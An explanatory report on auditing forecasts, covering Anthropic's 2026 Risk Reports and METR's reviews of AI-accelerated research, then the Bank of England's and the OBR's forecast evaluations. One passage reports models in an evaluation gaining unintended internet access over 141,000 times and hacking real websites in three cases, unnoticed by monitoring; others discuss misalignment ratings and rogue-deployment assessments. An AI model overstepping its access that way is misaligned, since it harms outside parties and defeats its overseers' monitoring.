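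The policy does require public grading in one area. Anthropic must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safeguards "against which we will openly grade our progress". It leaves old versions online and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. Anthropic published the first grades on 2 April 2026. It reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects on security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

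Anthropic had met both goals within six weeks of the new policy taking effect. They were probably close to done when it set them, so the grades are weak evidence of its foresight. One of the goals was only to begin projects. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be a better test.

Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review, but it did not do so for the August report.

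The terms for a compulsory review are good. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive a report with almost no redactions and comment on the reasoning, the risk ratings and the redactions. They may publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review compulsory, and it bases that decision on the same estimate the reviewers would check.

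### How much does AI speed up the research?

The Anthropic estimate on which the threshold depends can be followed through most of 2026. It is easy to misread because it involves at least three different speeds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how these speeds are related. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

The policy counts ninefold progress as a normal year, with computing power and the efficiency of training methods each tripling. Doubled progress means 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' improvement in one. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of experiments, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four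 to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten by now, because good ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Under Cotra's assumptions, this is roughly compatible with progress only twice as fast. Those assumptions are open to dispute, and Kwa, a METR researcher who also estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, notes that others at METR disagree.

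Anthropic itself wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it twice had to clarify which speed it meant. In April 2026 it specified that the threshold referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall rate stayed flat.

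Both changes made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic had reasons for them, since the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing AI research and a flat overall rate is weak evidence of that. Mowshowitz still expects frontier developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model that seems harmless would technically cross it. Anyone who forecast in February when Anthropic would meet the threshold would have needed to specify which wording counted.

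#### February

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for AI research that applied at the time. It warned that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In its Risk Report that month, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field as very low.

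METR reviewed this part of the report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the other evidence included internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public.

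METR agreed with the rating, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of new evidence that had emerged since the launch of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in a key field, and nobody had publicly reported that it did.

Comparing only the prediction with the outcome would therefore have shown Anthropic to be fully correct. METR's objection to the reasoning turned out to be more useful. METR wrote that the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before fully automating it. Within nine months, METR concluded that this had probably happened.

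#### August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public wording on acceleration with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

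Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

The public statement may well have been true, but it was a poor record of what the company believed, apparently that the chance of having passed a factor of two was somewhat less than half. If Anthropic had published a probability, such as "a 40% chance that we have already passed a factor of two", readers would have known how close it was to the threshold, and someone could have scored the number later. The omission also had a practical effect, because an outside review is compulsory only when a model crosses the threshold.

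METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also considered it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to warn of danger from later models if AI research keeps accelerating.

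#### November

METR published that review on 5 November along with its own study of the acceleration, which it had carried out from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the set-up and the main figures. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

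*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". The access included benchmark scores of unreleased models and "forecasts of a future model's metrics". METR therefore had some of the material a retrospective audit would need, but it was measuring the speed of progress, not the accuracy of the forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

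The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress on this index since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
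| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. The figure of 1.4 is a more serious complication, and METR considers two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. If the earlier figures were too low, they may account for part of the apparent acceleration.

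On the other hand, the index might miss some of the progress that matters here. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on it than the earlier Mythos 5, a difference Mowshowitz equates with about a month's progress. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The central estimate was that progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, so without AI's contribution it would have run at about 1.2 times that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thought that factors other than AI had played a part in late 2025. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

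Anthropic had published lower numbers. It put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. An outsider with access only to released models would therefore have seen less of the acceleration.

Few people had recorded what they expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If Greenblatt meant the same quantity, his forecast was too low by 0.6 to 0.75. Anthropic published no forecast of the figure, so its error cannot be calculated.

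### What METR could not publish

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. Cotra notes that the redactions covered the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic also withheld the analysis of obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. METR saw no such obstacles, which is probably the most alarming finding in the study, but the public can't check the analysis behind it.

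The evidence might not have settled the matter even if it had been public. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the material could help its rivals go faster. That concern is serious, since a report that warned of accelerating AI research and also explained how to accelerate it would do harm. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would redact much the same material, so readers can't determine the motive from the redactions.

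As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was awkward in places because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal.

The terms had been stricter for a review of the same Risk Report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because the public would never see a review that the company had blocked.

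### The threshold announcement

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its share sale, is dated 2 November. Cotra quotes the company's statement from that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. METR published its study on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, basing this on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

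Cotra had concluded from METR's study and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reason not to go that far, because METR's central estimate on the index was below two, its range was wide, and the acceleration fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Declaring the threshold met based on expectation alone was also more cautious than waiting for better data.

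But if the statement had said the doubling had already happened, readers would have wanted to know when, and whether the August report had missed it. Describing the doubling as expected, without naming models or dates, avoided those questions. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to word such statements carefully.

The wording may also affect the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. Outside review is required when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic maintains that only future models will cross it, the company could argue that this requirement does not yet apply. It has not made this argument, and the trust could request a review anyway.

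### Two ratings that went up

In the August report Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

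To arrive at the rating, Anthropic takes each kind of misalignment and multiplies the probability that it exists, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives these factors in words. It calls severe misalignment across a broad range of situations "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed, and safeguards "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm. If one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1% probability with a fifth of the harm remaining, and another takes them to mean 5% with two fifths remaining, their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. Both could call the result "low", and no later event would show which reader was right.

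Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but doubts some of the arguments, particularly the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic missed this in its routine monitoring and discovered it only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records, a kind of retrospective check.

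Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model disclosed its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful. But it criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. According to the review, senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

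The other revision followed Anthropic's discovery that a safeguard against misuse had not covered one part of the company's own operations for eleven months, until April 2026. Staff searched the records from that period and found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But the company wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It now rates the corresponding risk in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published.

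The safeguard correction is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a forecast error, because it concerns the same models at the same date as the February rating. The new misalignment rating covers newer models, so the change does not show that the February rating was wrong. As far as Anthropic could tell, nobody had been harmed by the safeguard error, but its rating had rested on a false belief about its own safeguards. The February rating also did badly by the usual test of efficiency, because Anthropic already had the relevant facts and would have found them by checking where the safeguard was running.

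The policy helped here because it requires Anthropic to report departures from the practices it has described. It does not require a table of past and present ratings, though one would help readers. For example, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as unchanged at "low", but METR's review gives the February rating as "very low".

### What OpenAI and Google publish

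In August 2026 The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. OpenAI and Google publish assessments of their models against capability thresholds, and OpenAI has released its record of pretraining loss. Google's warning about Gemini's cyber abilities and its later report on Gemini 3 Pro amount to a forecast and an outcome, but readers have to find and connect the two documents themselves.

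The best basis for comparing the companies is an outside assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside the developer's control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

Secrecy was much less of a problem than in the later study of Anthropic. METR said the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. One likely reason is that a company can explain how it supervises its agents without revealing how it trains its models. If METR repeated the exercise with the same questions, readers could compare each company's results over time.

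## How do central banks audit their own forecasts?

The Bank of England has published forecasts of the British economy every quarter since 1992. This gives it a long series of dated predictions that anyone can compare with the outcome, which AI developers lack. The forecasts help the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee set interest rates, with the aim of keeping inflation at 2%. In January 2026 Bank staff published their first Forecast Evaluation Report, which audits the forecasts from 2015 to 2025. They also published a technical paper by Abiry and colleagues on the methods.

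### The errors behind the audit

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% at the end of that year and return to around 2% by the end of 2023. Instead, it reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecast for that time.

In July 2023 the Bank of England's board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His team held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the meetings where the committee set interest rates. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found little reason to single out the Bank for criticism. Between spring 2021 and autumn 2023, its typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the European Central Bank and 3.1 for the Bank of Canada. Private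 forecasters of British inflation had a typical error of 4.7 points, and their errors moved closely with the Bank's, with a correlation of 0.97.

Bernanke was harsher about how the Bank made its forecasts. Staff started from the previous forecast and made small changes to it, which Bernanke called incrementalism. They also added their own judgements to compensate for weak models. Both practices can hide a faulty model. Some key software was out of date, and staff often had to move results between models by hand, which left less time for studying old errors. Bernanke's fifth recommendation was that staff highlight significant errors and trace their sources, "particularly errors that are not due to unanticipated shocks" to the assumptions fed into the forecast.

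Bernanke also suggested using this analysis to test for groupthink. If the errors come mainly from events such as a jump in world energy prices, groupthink is probably not the problem. If staff keep failing to correct their models or judgements, the Bank may need to pay more attention to people who disagree with it.

The Bank promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, and the audit is part of its response. For more than a decade, it had already published a short review of recent forecast errors in most years, and its Independent Evaluation Office had examined its longer forecasting record in 2015. The new audit combines the two approaches.

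### What counts as an error

An auditor has to decide which forecasts belong together before averaging their errors. Forecasts for the distant future are usually worse, so Bank staff grade those for the current quarter separately from those for one, two and three years ahead. These are five consecutive forecasts of inflation a year ahead, from the data in Abiry and colleagues' paper:

| Forecast made in | Quarter forecast | Forecast | Outturn | Forecast error (points) |
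|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Q4 2022 | 3.40% | 10.78% | +7.38 |
| February 2022 | Q1 2023 | 5.21% | 10.26% | +5.05 |
| May 2022 | Q2 2023 | 6.65% | 8.34% | +1.69 |
| August 2022 | Q3 2023 | 9.52% | 6.70% | −2.82 |
| November 2022 | Q4 2023 | 5.20% | 4.21% | −0.99 |

The auditor also has to choose which version of the official data to judge forecasts against. Statisticians revise figures for output and wages for years, though they do not revise the official inflation figures. The Bank uses the figures available three years after the first release, or the latest ones if three years have not passed. For forecasts made since August 2021, the typical error on output growth in the current quarter is 0.5 points against the first published figures and 1.4 points against the later ones. Much of the larger error comes from faulty data about the recent past, which the forecasters had to use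 as their starting point.

When staff build rival forecasts for comparison, they refit each model for every quarter, using only the data and assumptions available at the time. A model fitted to the full record up to 2025 would have an unfair advantage over any forecaster in 2021, because its data would include the later rise in British inflation to 11%. Refitting requires staff to keep every old version of the data, and the accompanying data set has about two million records. An AI developer that overwrote its old test results could not make this kind of comparison.

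### Accuracy, bias and efficiency

The Bank's main measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error. For n forecast errors e₁ to eₙ, it is

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n].

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The five errors in the table have an RMSE of 4.28 points and an average absolute error of 3.59 points. The November 2021 forecast alone accounts for more than half of the sum of squared errors.

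To test for bias, staff average the signed errors and check whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The average here is +2.06 points, about 1.1 times its standard error, which measures how much such an average varies by chance. With five independent errors, that ratio would have to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these forecasts do not establish a bias. The errors are not independent, because forecasts made three months apart miss many of the same surprises. The Bank adjusts its standard errors for this overlap.

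The main test of efficiency is a regression of the outturn on the forecast:

outturn = a + b × forecast + u,

where u is an error that averages zero. For an efficient forecast, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Suppose that the regression instead gives a = 1 and b = 0.5. When the Bank forecasts 6%, inflation then tends to be 4%, and when it forecasts 0%, inflation tends to be 1%. Halving every forecast and adding one point would have made the forecasts more accurate. If the average forecast were 2%, these errors would cancel out and the bias test would miss the problem.

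Staff also examine how they revised each forecast as the target date approached. An efficient forecaster changes a forecast only in response to news, so past revisions should not predict either the next revision or the error that remains. If inflation still tends to exceed the forecast after staff have raised it, their upward revisions are too small.

The results for forecasts a year ahead, in percentage points, were as follows:

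| | RMSE, 2015–19 | RMSE, 2022–25 | Average error, 2015–19 | Average error, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Output growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) independently evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts. From 2019 to 2023, the average error a year ahead was +1.4 points, but the median was −0.2. A few very large errors account for much of the average. If the Bank had consistently forecast too low, the median would have been positive too.

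The wage forecasts were too high before the pandemic and too low after it. These errors would partly cancel out in a single average for the decade, so Abiry and colleagues repeated the bias test on a moving four-year window. Repeated testing produces more false alarms, so they set a stricter threshold. The bias was significant both before and after the pandemic.

The Bank's unemployment forecasts show the clearest persistent fault. From 2015 to 2025, they were too high on average at every horizon, a tendency the Independent Evaluation Office had already found in 2015. They also failed seven of the eight efficiency tests. The inflation forecasts failed only one, the regression of actual inflation on the three-year-ahead forecast.

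Another test checks whether the forecast for one variable predicts the error in another, which can help staff find the part of a model that needs repair. If inflation tends to exceed its forecast when the Bank has forecast high wage growth, the Bank probably underestimates how much wages push up prices. Kanngiesser and Willems applied this test to the Bank's forecasts in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at BoE*. The results suggest that the Bank underestimated the effect of wages on inflation two to three years later, and how strongly and quickly higher interest rates bring inflation down. Bank staff treat these results as leads for further work, because the results depend heavily on the years included and each test looks at only two variables.

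All these tests treat errors in either direction as equally bad. Coroneo points out that a central bank may consider unexpectedly high inflation worse than unexpectedly low inflation, in which case it may sensibly lean towards high forecasts, which would then look biased. An AI developer's forecasts would also look biased if it deliberately leaned towards overestimating danger.

### Rival forecasts

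An RMSE of 3.7 points could mean that the forecasters were poor or that the times were hard. To separate the two, staff compared the Bank with four baseline forecasts:

- a simple model that predicts each variable from its own last one or two values;
- a statistical model of 20 economic variables;
- COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, without any human judgement added;
- the average of outside forecasters.

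Staff divide each rival forecast's RMSE by the Bank's, so a ratio above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. For inflation a year ahead, the ratios were 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1 respectively. At two and three years, nearly all the rival forecasts were about as accurate as the Bank's, although COMPASS was slightly more accurate, with a ratio of 0.9.

Staff concluded that none of the rivals would have outperformed the Bank over the decade. This is fair for the four variables together, but the simple model was clearly better at forecasting unemployment in the short run. Its ratio was 0.8 for forecasts a year ahead and 0.3 for the current quarter. Part of the reason is that the Bank's forecasts, by convention, assume only announced government policy. The February 2021 forecast left out an extension of the pandemic furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who could not work, although many people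 expected one. The government announced the extension soon afterwards, and unemployment was lower than forecast. Staff acknowledge that the errors were also fairly large at other times.

The small advantage of COMPASS is less damaging than it looks, because the version in the comparison benefited from hindsight. It entered use in February 2025, after staff had improved how it handled energy in response to the crisis. Although it received only the data available at the time of each forecast, its designers already knew which kind of shock had mattered.

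The tie with outside forecasters is also hard to interpret. Coroneo found the Bank about as accurate as a panel of about 30 professionals, but suggests that both may have relied on the same market expectations of interest rates. Forecasters who share assumptions can all make the same avoidable mistake. The simple model doesn't use information about interest rates or energy, and in 2022–25 its inflation forecasts a year ahead were too low by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the Bank's. The model's larger errors are better evidence that the period was unusually hard to forecast.

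### Rerunning a forecast with the shocks known

The Bank's forecasts depend on assumptions. In August 2021, it assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that oil and gas prices would stay near their latest level. Both proved badly wrong. Markets implied that the Bank's interest rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the committee raised it by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. The assumed gas price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual price.

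Staff measure how much of an error came from such assumptions by rerunning the model with the actual path in place of the assumed one and everything else unchanged. The change in the forecast is the part of the error due to the assumption.

For the last quarter of 2022, the August 2021 forecast was 8.2 points too low. Staff estimate that energy prices account for about four points of this. Other world prices, which rose because of supply-chain disruption after the pandemic, account for almost one more point if they affected British prices in the usual way. Staff attribute a further two points to firms passing on these costs faster and more fully than usual.

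Abiry and colleagues ran a broader version that corrected nine assumptions together, which explained 5.7 of the 8.2 points. Energy contributed 3.9 points, world prices 1.9 and a weaker pound 0.4. The other assumptions, including interest rates, together subtracted about half a point.

These estimates are useful, but they do not cleanly separate bad luck from bad modelling. Staff calculated the effect of energy prices with the model they adopted in 2025, and the 2021 model might have responded differently to the correct prices. The extra two points for world prices are mostly a modelling error, though an understandable one, because the 2021 models would have missed them even with perfect knowledge of those prices. Abiry and colleagues also warn that interest rates rose in response to the other shocks, so counting them as a separate cause is somewhat artificial.

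After the peak, the shocks no longer explain the errors. Forecasts made since August 2021 underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly two percentage points on average, and wage growth by nearly three. Staff reran each forecast with corrected assumptions and the models used at the time, but this explained little of the inflation error. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have left inflation lower than expected.

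Staff think second-round effects were probably important. People who had seen prices rise expected further increases and won higher pay, which raised firms' costs and led them to raise prices again. In one model, this effect added nearly a percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Another possibility is a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. Staff had too little data to settle the matter, with 13 errors for forecasts one year ahead and only five for three years ahead.

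By Bernanke's test, groupthink probably didn't cause most of the error at the peak. The later errors on wages and the decade of errors on unemployment are more worrying, because the Bank seems to have been slow to correct them. Staff have since improved the treatment of energy, built a new model of world export prices and shortened the assumed delay before interest rates affect the economy. Their work on wages and unemployment is less advanced.

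### Did the Bank react too slowly?

In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's forecasting failure, but argue that "tardy reactions also mattered". They think several large errors in the same direction are a sign that a trend has changed, and that a forecaster should act on it at once.

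If a model keeps forecasting 2% while inflation rises to 3%, 4% and then 5%, a common remedy is to add the latest error, three points, to the next forecast. That gives 5%, which is still too low if inflation reaches 6%. Castle and colleagues would instead estimate the new trend from the growing errors and forecast 6%. They found that this approach would have produced substantially better forecasts than the Bank's in 2021–24.

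The Bank's errors did show such a pattern. Its forecasts for one quarter ahead were too low by about 0.9 points in August 2021, 1.7 in November and 2.1 in February 2022. By May 2022, the Bank could have known only the first two of these errors, and it was already making large revisions. Its forecast for the last quarter of 2022 rose from 3.4% in November 2021 to 5.8% in February, 10.2% in May and 13.1% in August. The August forecast was 2.3 points too high, and extending the upward trend at that point could have made the error larger.

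In INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, Castle concedes that the team's forecasts have a related weakness. They are very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift", which is when policymakers most need them. The team proposes adding its method to the Bank's set of models, and Abiry and colleagues call it a potentially valuable extension of their tools.

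The criticism does not refute the Bank's account of the peak, because past errors could not have revealed in August 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine. It is more convincing about what happened afterwards. The committee took until August 2023 to set out its view that second-round effects would fade more slowly than they had emerged. Bernanke's complaint about incrementalism also supports this part of the criticism, as does the finding that past revisions to the unemployment forecast predicted later ones.

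The Bank's own test of its inflation forecasts is inconclusive. For forecasts up to five quarters ahead, inflation tended to exceed the forecast after an upward revision, as it would if forecasters reacted too little to new information. But the estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the pattern.

### Who did the checking

Bank staff wrote the audit of forecasts that staff and the committee had produced. In the foreword, the chief economist, Huw Pill, writes that people should judge the committee by whether it sets good policy to meet the inflation target, since forecasts are only a means to that end. This is a reasonable view of a central bank's job, but it is also convenient for an institution whose forecasts have just gone badly wrong.

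The Bank's best safeguard was to publish its code and data as a free software package, so a sceptic can change the years, use a different version of the outturns or add another rival forecast. The Bank also took technical guidance from three academics, including Jennifer Castle, one of its critics.

The package contains the statistical tests but not the reruns, which will make it harder for outsiders to check the claim that energy explains half of the peak error. Staff did not evaluate the probability ranges that the Bank used to publish around its forecasts, so the audit provides no evidence on calibration. They also did not grade the individual judgements that people added to the models' results, although they intend to record and evaluate these more systematically.

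The US Federal Reserve publishes less about its own errors. Four times a year it releases its policymakers' individual projections without their names, along with a table showing the typical size of past errors by several private and government forecasters. The table indicates how uncertain the projections are, but it cannot show whether the policymakers themselves tend to forecast too high or too low. The Fed keeps its staff's forecasts secret for five years.

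In addition to its own evaluations, the Bank of England commissioned outside reviews from David Stockton after the financial crisis and Ben Bernanke after the inflation surge. An outsider with access to staff and meetings can discover things that error statistics such as RMSE do not show, for example that the Bank's staff were moving results between models by hand.

Even a well-designed audit depends on the forecaster continuing to make forecasts. In April 2026, three months after publishing its audit, the Bank issued three scenarios for the economy and no central forecast. It had last omitted a central forecast in May 2020. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) attributes the decision to extreme uncertainty and notes that none of the scenarios was the staff's or the committee's best guess. An auditor can check whether a scenario's conclusions followed from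 its assumptions, but cannot calculate an ordinary forecast error for that quarter.

Taylor wants to keep the central forecast despite its recent record. From February 2025 to February 2026, its errors were again mostly in one direction, but this time inflation was lower than forecast. Taylor attributes part of the error to the assumed path for interest rates, which is based on market rates. Those rates include compensation for risk, so they overstate how high investors expect the Bank's rate to be. Taylor would give more weight to the committee's judgements and less to mechanical assumptions.

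## How do fiscal councils audit budget forecasts, and what does the law require of them?

The Bank of England makes forecasts mainly to guide its own decisions on interest rates. Finance ministries are more tempted to forecast optimistically, because doing so makes tax cuts and new spending look affordable. The British government collected £1,139 billion in taxes and other receipts in the financial year 2024-25. A ministry that assumed an economy 1% larger in cash terms could have planned on roughly £11 billion of extra revenue without raising any tax. If such growth doesn't happen, the government has to borrow the money.

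European finance ministries tended to forecast too much growth and, as a result, too little borrowing. According to *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (2020), these biases were one reason the EU revised its budget rules in the early 2010s, though forecasts made under the new rules erred towards pessimism.

Many governments have a fiscal council produce or check their budget forecasts. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the government's official economic and budget forecasts. In the EU, five of the 31 fiscal councils produce the economic forecast behind the national budget, and 14 endorse one made by someone else, according to the European Commission's report *On the capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025).

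### The British duty to look back

The law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The latest assessment, the *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), appeared in June and covers 2024-25. Because the OBR forecasts up to five years ahead, it can assess several forecasts of the same year, made at different times. The report assesses the forecasts from March 2024, March 2023 and July 2020, which were one, two and five years ahead.

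The OBR graded its central scenario from July 2020, which was not an official forecast. It had published an official forecast in March 2020, shortly before Britain's first lockdown and before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. Using the July scenario instead is reasonable, since there is little to learn from a forecast that assumed no pandemic, but it means the OBR decided afterwards which of its predictions to discuss. It disclosed the choice and put the figures for the March forecast in a supplementary table, so readers can use those instead.

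Where it can, the OBR divides the difference between forecast and outturn into four parts:

- economic factors, such as inflation or wages that differed from the forecast;
- policy changes that the government announced after the forecast, at their originally estimated cost;
- classification changes, when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector;
- fiscal forecasting differences, which are whatever remains, including faults in the models and in staff judgements.

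The OBR also says it identifies genuine errors, meaning mistakes that staff would have corrected before publication if they had spotted them. Its tables have no separate column for them. For example, the March 2023 forecast overstated debt interest by about £5 billion because of how a model treated debt due for repayment. The OBR calls this a "model correction" and counts it among the forecasting differences.

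### Borrowing in 2024-25

The government borrowed £152 billion in 2024-25, far more than the OBR had predicted at any of the three dates.

| Forecast made in | Forecast borrowing | Spending, outturn minus forecast | Receipts, outturn minus forecast | Forecast error for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (scenario) | 116 | +216 | +180 | +36 |
| March 2023 | 85 | +101 | +35 | +66 |
| March 2024 | 87 | +64 | 0 | +65 |

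The July 2020 scenario, the oldest of the three predictions, had the smallest error for borrowing, but only because very large errors in spending and tax revenue nearly cancelled out. The OBR had not foreseen the inflation that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which raised both spending and revenue. An auditor who looked only at borrowing would have judged this scenario the best of the three.

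The forecast for receipts in March 2024 looks almost perfect in pounds because its errors cancelled out. Stronger earnings and other economic factors raised receipts by £20 billion, while forecasting differences lowered them by about the same amount. As a share of GDP, however, receipts were 2.1 percentage points below the forecast, largely because statisticians had since revised GDP upwards.

The OBR explains separately why spending and receipts differed from its forecasts. Combining its figures shows how much each cause changed borrowing. For instance, economic factors raised spending by £40 billion and receipts by £68 billion compared with the March 2023 forecast, so they reduced borrowing by £28 billion.

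| Cause | Effect on borrowing, compared with March 2023 forecast | Effect on borrowing, compared with March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors | −28 | −2 |
| Later policy changes | +53 | +25 |
| Classification changes | +2 | +2 |
| Fiscal forecasting differences | +39 | +40 |
| Total | +66 | +65 |

In its summary, the OBR attributes the errors largely to the energy price shock of 2022 and the government's large policy responses to it. For the March 2023 forecast, this explanation holds only if much of the £53 billion of policy changes counts as a response to the shock. Some of it should, because the government had set departments' budgets in cash in 2021 and ministers topped them up after inflation reduced what the money could buy. The estimated £19 billion of cuts to National Insurance, a tax on earnings, are harder to explain this way.

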